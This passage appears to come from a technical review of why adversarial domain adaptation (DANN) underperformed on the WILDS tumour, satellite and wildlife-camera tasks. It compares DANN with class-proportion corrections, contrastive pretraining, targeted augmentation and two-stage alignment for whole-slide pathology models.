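The difference in class proportions is the most likely explanation. Half the labelled patches contain tumour tissue by design. The unlabelled patches were drawn at random from whole slides, where about 95% of patches are normal. DANN therefore had to match a source with 50% tumour patches to a target with about 5%.

With exact alignment, a classifier that made no mistakes on the source would label half the unlabelled patches as tumours. Even if it found all five tumours in every 100 patches, it would also mislabel 45 of the 95 normal ones, or 47%. On a test set with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, its accuracy could not exceed 76%, assuming the test patches of each class resemble the unlabelled ones. DANN's 68.4% is below this limit and the source-only network's 82.0% is above it.

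Noisy Student and SwAV did well with the same unbalanced patches, so the patches were still useful. Neither method requires the source and target features to have the same distribution. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch don't require this either, but they did badly. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating the predicted labels in every batch may be harmful.

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, studied class proportions more broadly. They varied the target proportions in 14 datasets, including the WILDS tumour and satellite images, to create 560 source-target pairs. Popular adaptation methods, both adversarial and self-training, often beat source-only training when the proportions stayed the same but often did worse under severe changes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had reported gains from class weights in their own experiments, but CDAN with those weights also often failed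 to beat source-only training in *RLSbench*.

A simpler correction worked better. In each pass through the data, Garg and colleagues sampled equal numbers of source images from each true class and equal numbers of target images from each predicted class. After training, they multiplied the network's class probabilities by estimates of the class proportions in the target data, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the proportions had changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when they had not.

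Class proportions explain the satellite results less convincingly, because Garg and colleagues describe the original shifts in proportions across their datasets as minor or absent. DANN also neither helped nor did measurable harm on the satellite images.

### Tuning and the kind of unlabelled data

Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random combinations of settings for each method and chose the best using labelled images from another domain, which for tumours was a fourth hospital. In practice, such labels are more likely to be available than labels from the target domain, but settings that suit the fourth hospital may not suit the fifth, which was the target. DANN also has more settings than source-only training, so ten attempts cover them less thoroughly. The lowest adversarial strength in the search was 0.1, so the search could not switch alignment off.

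Sagawa and colleagues found that the settings could significantly affect accuracy on new domains. Choosing when to stop training is also difficult on the tumour task. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2 on images from the three source hospitals. The loss on held-out source images was lowest at the eighth pass through the data, but the network had already overfitted to the source by then. Better tuning might therefore have narrowed DANN's gap.

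For the wildlife cameras, the kind of unlabelled data probably matters more. The unlabelled images came from cameras that were not in the test, and no method beat source-only training. DANN's domain classifier only had to separate labelled from unlabelled images, so it treated 243 cameras as one domain and 3,215 as another. Each camera has its own background and mix of species, but two large groups of cameras may hardly differ on average, which would leave alignment little to remove. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that methods using each camera's identity could do better, but they did not test any.

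The tumour task had only three source hospitals, and its unlabelled patches came from the target hospital, so neither the number of domains nor the origin of the unlabelled images can explain the result.

When the researchers trained on the unlabelled images with their true labels added, the score rose from 32.2 to 44.0 on wildlife cameras and from 34.8 to 58.7 on satellite images.

### How pretraining can transfer without invariant features

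SwAV succeeds on tumours and satellite images without any loss that hides the domain. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation of how contrastive pretraining, the family of methods to which SwAV belongs, can help a network adapt in this way. This pretraining uses no labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to give the copies similar features while keeping the features of different images apart.

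Their simplest example has four pictures: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photo. Strong alterations can blur these categories. A recoloured photo may look like a sketch, and a small crop of a clock may look like part of a butterfly. Suppose two altered copies come from the same original, and the first looks like a clock sketch. The second might then look like

- another clock sketch, with probability ρ = 0.6
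- a butterfly sketch (new class), with probability β = 0.2
- a clock photo (new domain), with probability α = 0.15
- a butterfly photo (both new), with probability γ = 0.05.

The same probabilities apply when the first copy looks like any of the other three pictures. Together they form a 4 × 4 matrix, and the best features under the researchers' version of the contrastive loss are the matrix's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. There are four candidates:

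| Feature | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ρ + α + β + γ = 1.0 |
| Domain | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | ρ + β − α − γ = 0.6 |
| Class | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | ρ + α − β − γ = 0.5 |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | ρ + γ − α − β = 0.3 |

A network with room for three features keeps the first three. A domain classifier can use the domain feature to separate sketches from photos perfectly. But this feature has the same value for every sketch, so a maximum-margin classifier trained on sketches gives it no weight and relies on the class feature, which also works for photos. This is the harmless case discussed earlier, in which the features reveal the domain but the final layer doesn't use it.

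The example works because α and β are both larger than γ, so the alterations are more likely to change the class or the domain alone than both at once. If α and γ swap values, the class feature's eigenvalue falls to 0.3 and the mixed feature's rises to 0.5, so the network keeps the mixed feature. A classifier trained on sketches then gets every photo wrong, as it would after a swapped alignment. Shen, Jones and colleagues prove a version of the positive result for any number of classes, using random graphs in place of the four pictures.

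They also tested the explanation on real images. They trained every network with the same strong augmentation and no ImageNet pretraining. Living-17 and Entity-30 divide ImageNet's classes into broad groups and put different kinds of animal or object in the source and the target. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 are standard sets of small images. The table gives accuracy on the target.

| Training | DomainNet, 12 pairs | Living-17 | Entity-30 | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 |
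|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 37.7% | 63.3% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| DANN | 45.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 55.2% |
| Contrastive pretraining | 44.9% | 75.1% | 62.0% | 75.4% |

DANN clearly helped on three of the four, by 5 to 8 points, but pretraining did about as well on one of these and better on the other two. On DomainNet, a classifier distinguishing images of the same class from two domains was wrong 7.5% of the time with the pretrained features and 13.6% with DANN's. So the pretrained features contained more information about the domain, but they transferred almost equally well.

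Other measurements fit the theory. The directions that linear classifiers used to identify the class and the domain were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of about 0.02. Estimates of the ratios α/γ and β/γ accounted for 78% of the variation in accuracy across the 12 DomainNet pairs, after an adjustment for how hard each target was. That formula had two parameters fitted to only 12 points, so an experiment on Living-17 is stronger evidence. The researchers pretrained only on images whose domain was easiest to recognize, which left out the pictures that connect the domains. Accuracy was lower than with random subsets of the same size.

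This could explain why SwAV did so well on tumours but not on wildlife cameras. Changing the colours of a patch can make one hospital's stain look like another's, but cropping or recolouring a photo cannot move an animal to a different camera's background. Sagawa and colleagues did not measure the connections in either dataset, and the camera task also lacked unlabelled images from the target cameras.

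### Later results on tumours and cameras

Later experiments showed the same contrast. *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024), which also includes tests on WILDS, reports that contrastive pretraining raised tumour detection accuracy from 65.2% to 91.4%, but raised macro-F1 on wildlife camera images only from 30.4 to 31.2.

On the tumour data, augmentation designed for a particular shift can do almost as well as pretraining, and on the camera data it can do better. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), source-only training without augmentation scored 65.2% on the tumour data, and DANN scored 64.5%. General-purpose augmentation reached 75.3%, and randomly varying the stain colours reached 90.5%. On the camera data, the unaugmented network had a macro-F1 of 30.2 and CDAN had 28.6, while pasting animals onto other backgrounds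 raised the score to 36.5.

These augmentations also make a network less sensitive to the domain, but a person decides which differences the network should ignore. Stain colour is a reasonable choice because pathologists know that the shade of a stain does not make tissue cancerous. Adversarial alignment instead pushes the network to remove any difference that the domain classifier can use to tell domains apart, including a difference in how common tumours are.

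Networks pretrained on large collections of microscope slides have since removed much of the effect of this shift. *PRISM* (2026) trained classifiers at one of the five hospitals and tested them at another, using balanced classes and 140 to 14,000 labelled patches. Averaged over all 20 hospital pairs and six amounts of labelled data, six pathology networks had AUCs between 0.984 and 0.995, compared with 0.849 for CLIP. AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks the patches, so one with a high AUC could still make many errors at a new hospital if its threshold did not suit the scores there.

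As with contrastive pretraining, this accuracy does not depend on invariant features. In the evaluation of ten pathology networks mentioned earlier, the features of all but one predicted the medical centre with 93% to 99% accuracy (*PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, 2025).

### Whole slides from several hospitals

The shift remains a problem when classifying whole slides, which can contain thousands of patches and usually have only one label each. *AdaptMIL* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026) compared alignment with source-only training on such tasks. A frozen pathology network computes features for every patch, and a small trainable layer, the projection, transforms them. An attention module then sets each patch's weight in the average that represents the slide.

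The main test was to distinguish two types of lung cancer, using 489 slides from six hospitals. Models were trained on slides from one hospital and tested on held-out slides from another, for all 30 ordered pairs of hospitals. The table gives the average accuracy for three pathology networks, with both classes weighted equally.

| Training | UNI | CONCH-1.5 | H0-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 79.8% | 86.0% | 84.3% |
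| DANN, all parts together | 79.4% | 85.2% | 84.5% |
| MMD, all parts together | 82.2% | 86.8% | 80.9% |
| DANN, two stages | 81.4% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| MMD, two stages | 85.8% | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| Trained on the target hospital | 87.0% | 88.9% | 91.4% |

Adding DANN to ordinary training made almost no difference. Other alignment losses sometimes lowered accuracy, by up to 20 points. The researchers found a likely reason in the attention module. After training with MMD, the 50 patches with the most weight received 2.8 times the share of total weight that they did in source-only training. The network could apparently make slides from two hospitals look alike by choosing different patches to average, without making the features of any patch more similar. Both training losses fell as expected while accuracy at the target hospital got worse, so a user could not have detected the problem from the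 losses.

AdaptMIL prevents this by training in two stages. The first stage replaces the attention module with a plain average, so alignment can change only the projection. The second freezes the projection and trains the attention module on source labels alone. With MMD, AdaptMIL beat source-only training by 2.4 to 6.0 points.

The adversarial version gained much less, 0.6 to 1.9 points, and alignment may not be responsible for even that gain. When Vardi and colleagues kept the two stages but removed the alignment loss, accuracy with UNI was 81.4%, the same as with DANN.

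They also tried the MMD version on 404 lymph node slides from the five hospitals that supplied the WILDS tumour patches. Compared with source-only training, training all the parts together lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 86.1% with CONCH-1.5 and from 81.2% to 70.3% with H0-mini. The two-stage method raised H0-mini's accuracy to 89.3% and UNI's from 72.8% to 78.9%. It didn't help CONCH-1.5, which was already very accurate with source-only training and fell slightly to 95.6%.

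### Where alignment clearly helped

The same group reported larger gains on single patches in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026). They used 300 patches per hospital, with equal numbers from each class, to distinguish two types of lung cancer or two types of kidney cancer. Their loss has no adversary and compares source and target features within each class, using predicted labels for the target. Accuracy rose by 3.2 to 10.8 points over a linear classifier on the original features, and improved in 93% of hospital pairs.

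The gains were 2.8 to 9.8 points on target patches that the network had not used for adaptation. In a separate test where one class made up 70% of the target patches, they shrank to between 1.7 and 6.2 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because the adapted networks had their internal weights fine-tuned and the baseline did not. But a version that kept the pathology network frozen and trained a small additional network on its features still raised lung cancer accuracy with UNI from 78.8% to 83.9%, so fine-tuning the pathology network was not the main source of the gain.

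Adversarial alignment has had its most striking success between organs rather than hospitals. Nguyen (2026), in *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation*, trained ResNet-50 networks to classify images of adenocarcinoma, a type of cancer that occurs in many organs. A network trained on one organ was more than 98% accurate on that organ but barely worked on the others. A DANN trained on labelled breast and colon images and unlabelled lung images was 95.56% accurate on lung. Part of the improvement may come from the second labelled organ, since each baseline network was trained on only one.

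*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training removed hospital information from pathology features while preserving accuracy in classifying disease. This is evidence that such training doesn't have to destroy useful information, but preserving accuracy is a weaker result than improving it at a new hospital.

The successful studies had several things in common that the WILDS tasks lacked. Vardi and colleagues balanced the classes in both domains, and their gains shrank when they didn't. Nguyen's unadapted networks barely worked on other organs, so adaptation had far more errors to correct than it would with a well-augmented tumour classifier or a strong pathology network. In both studies the unlabelled images came from the target domain itself, whereas those for the wildlife cameras did not. The tumour task also used unlabelled images from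 its target domain, but about 95% of those patches were normal, the mixture a hospital would get by sampling its own slides at random.
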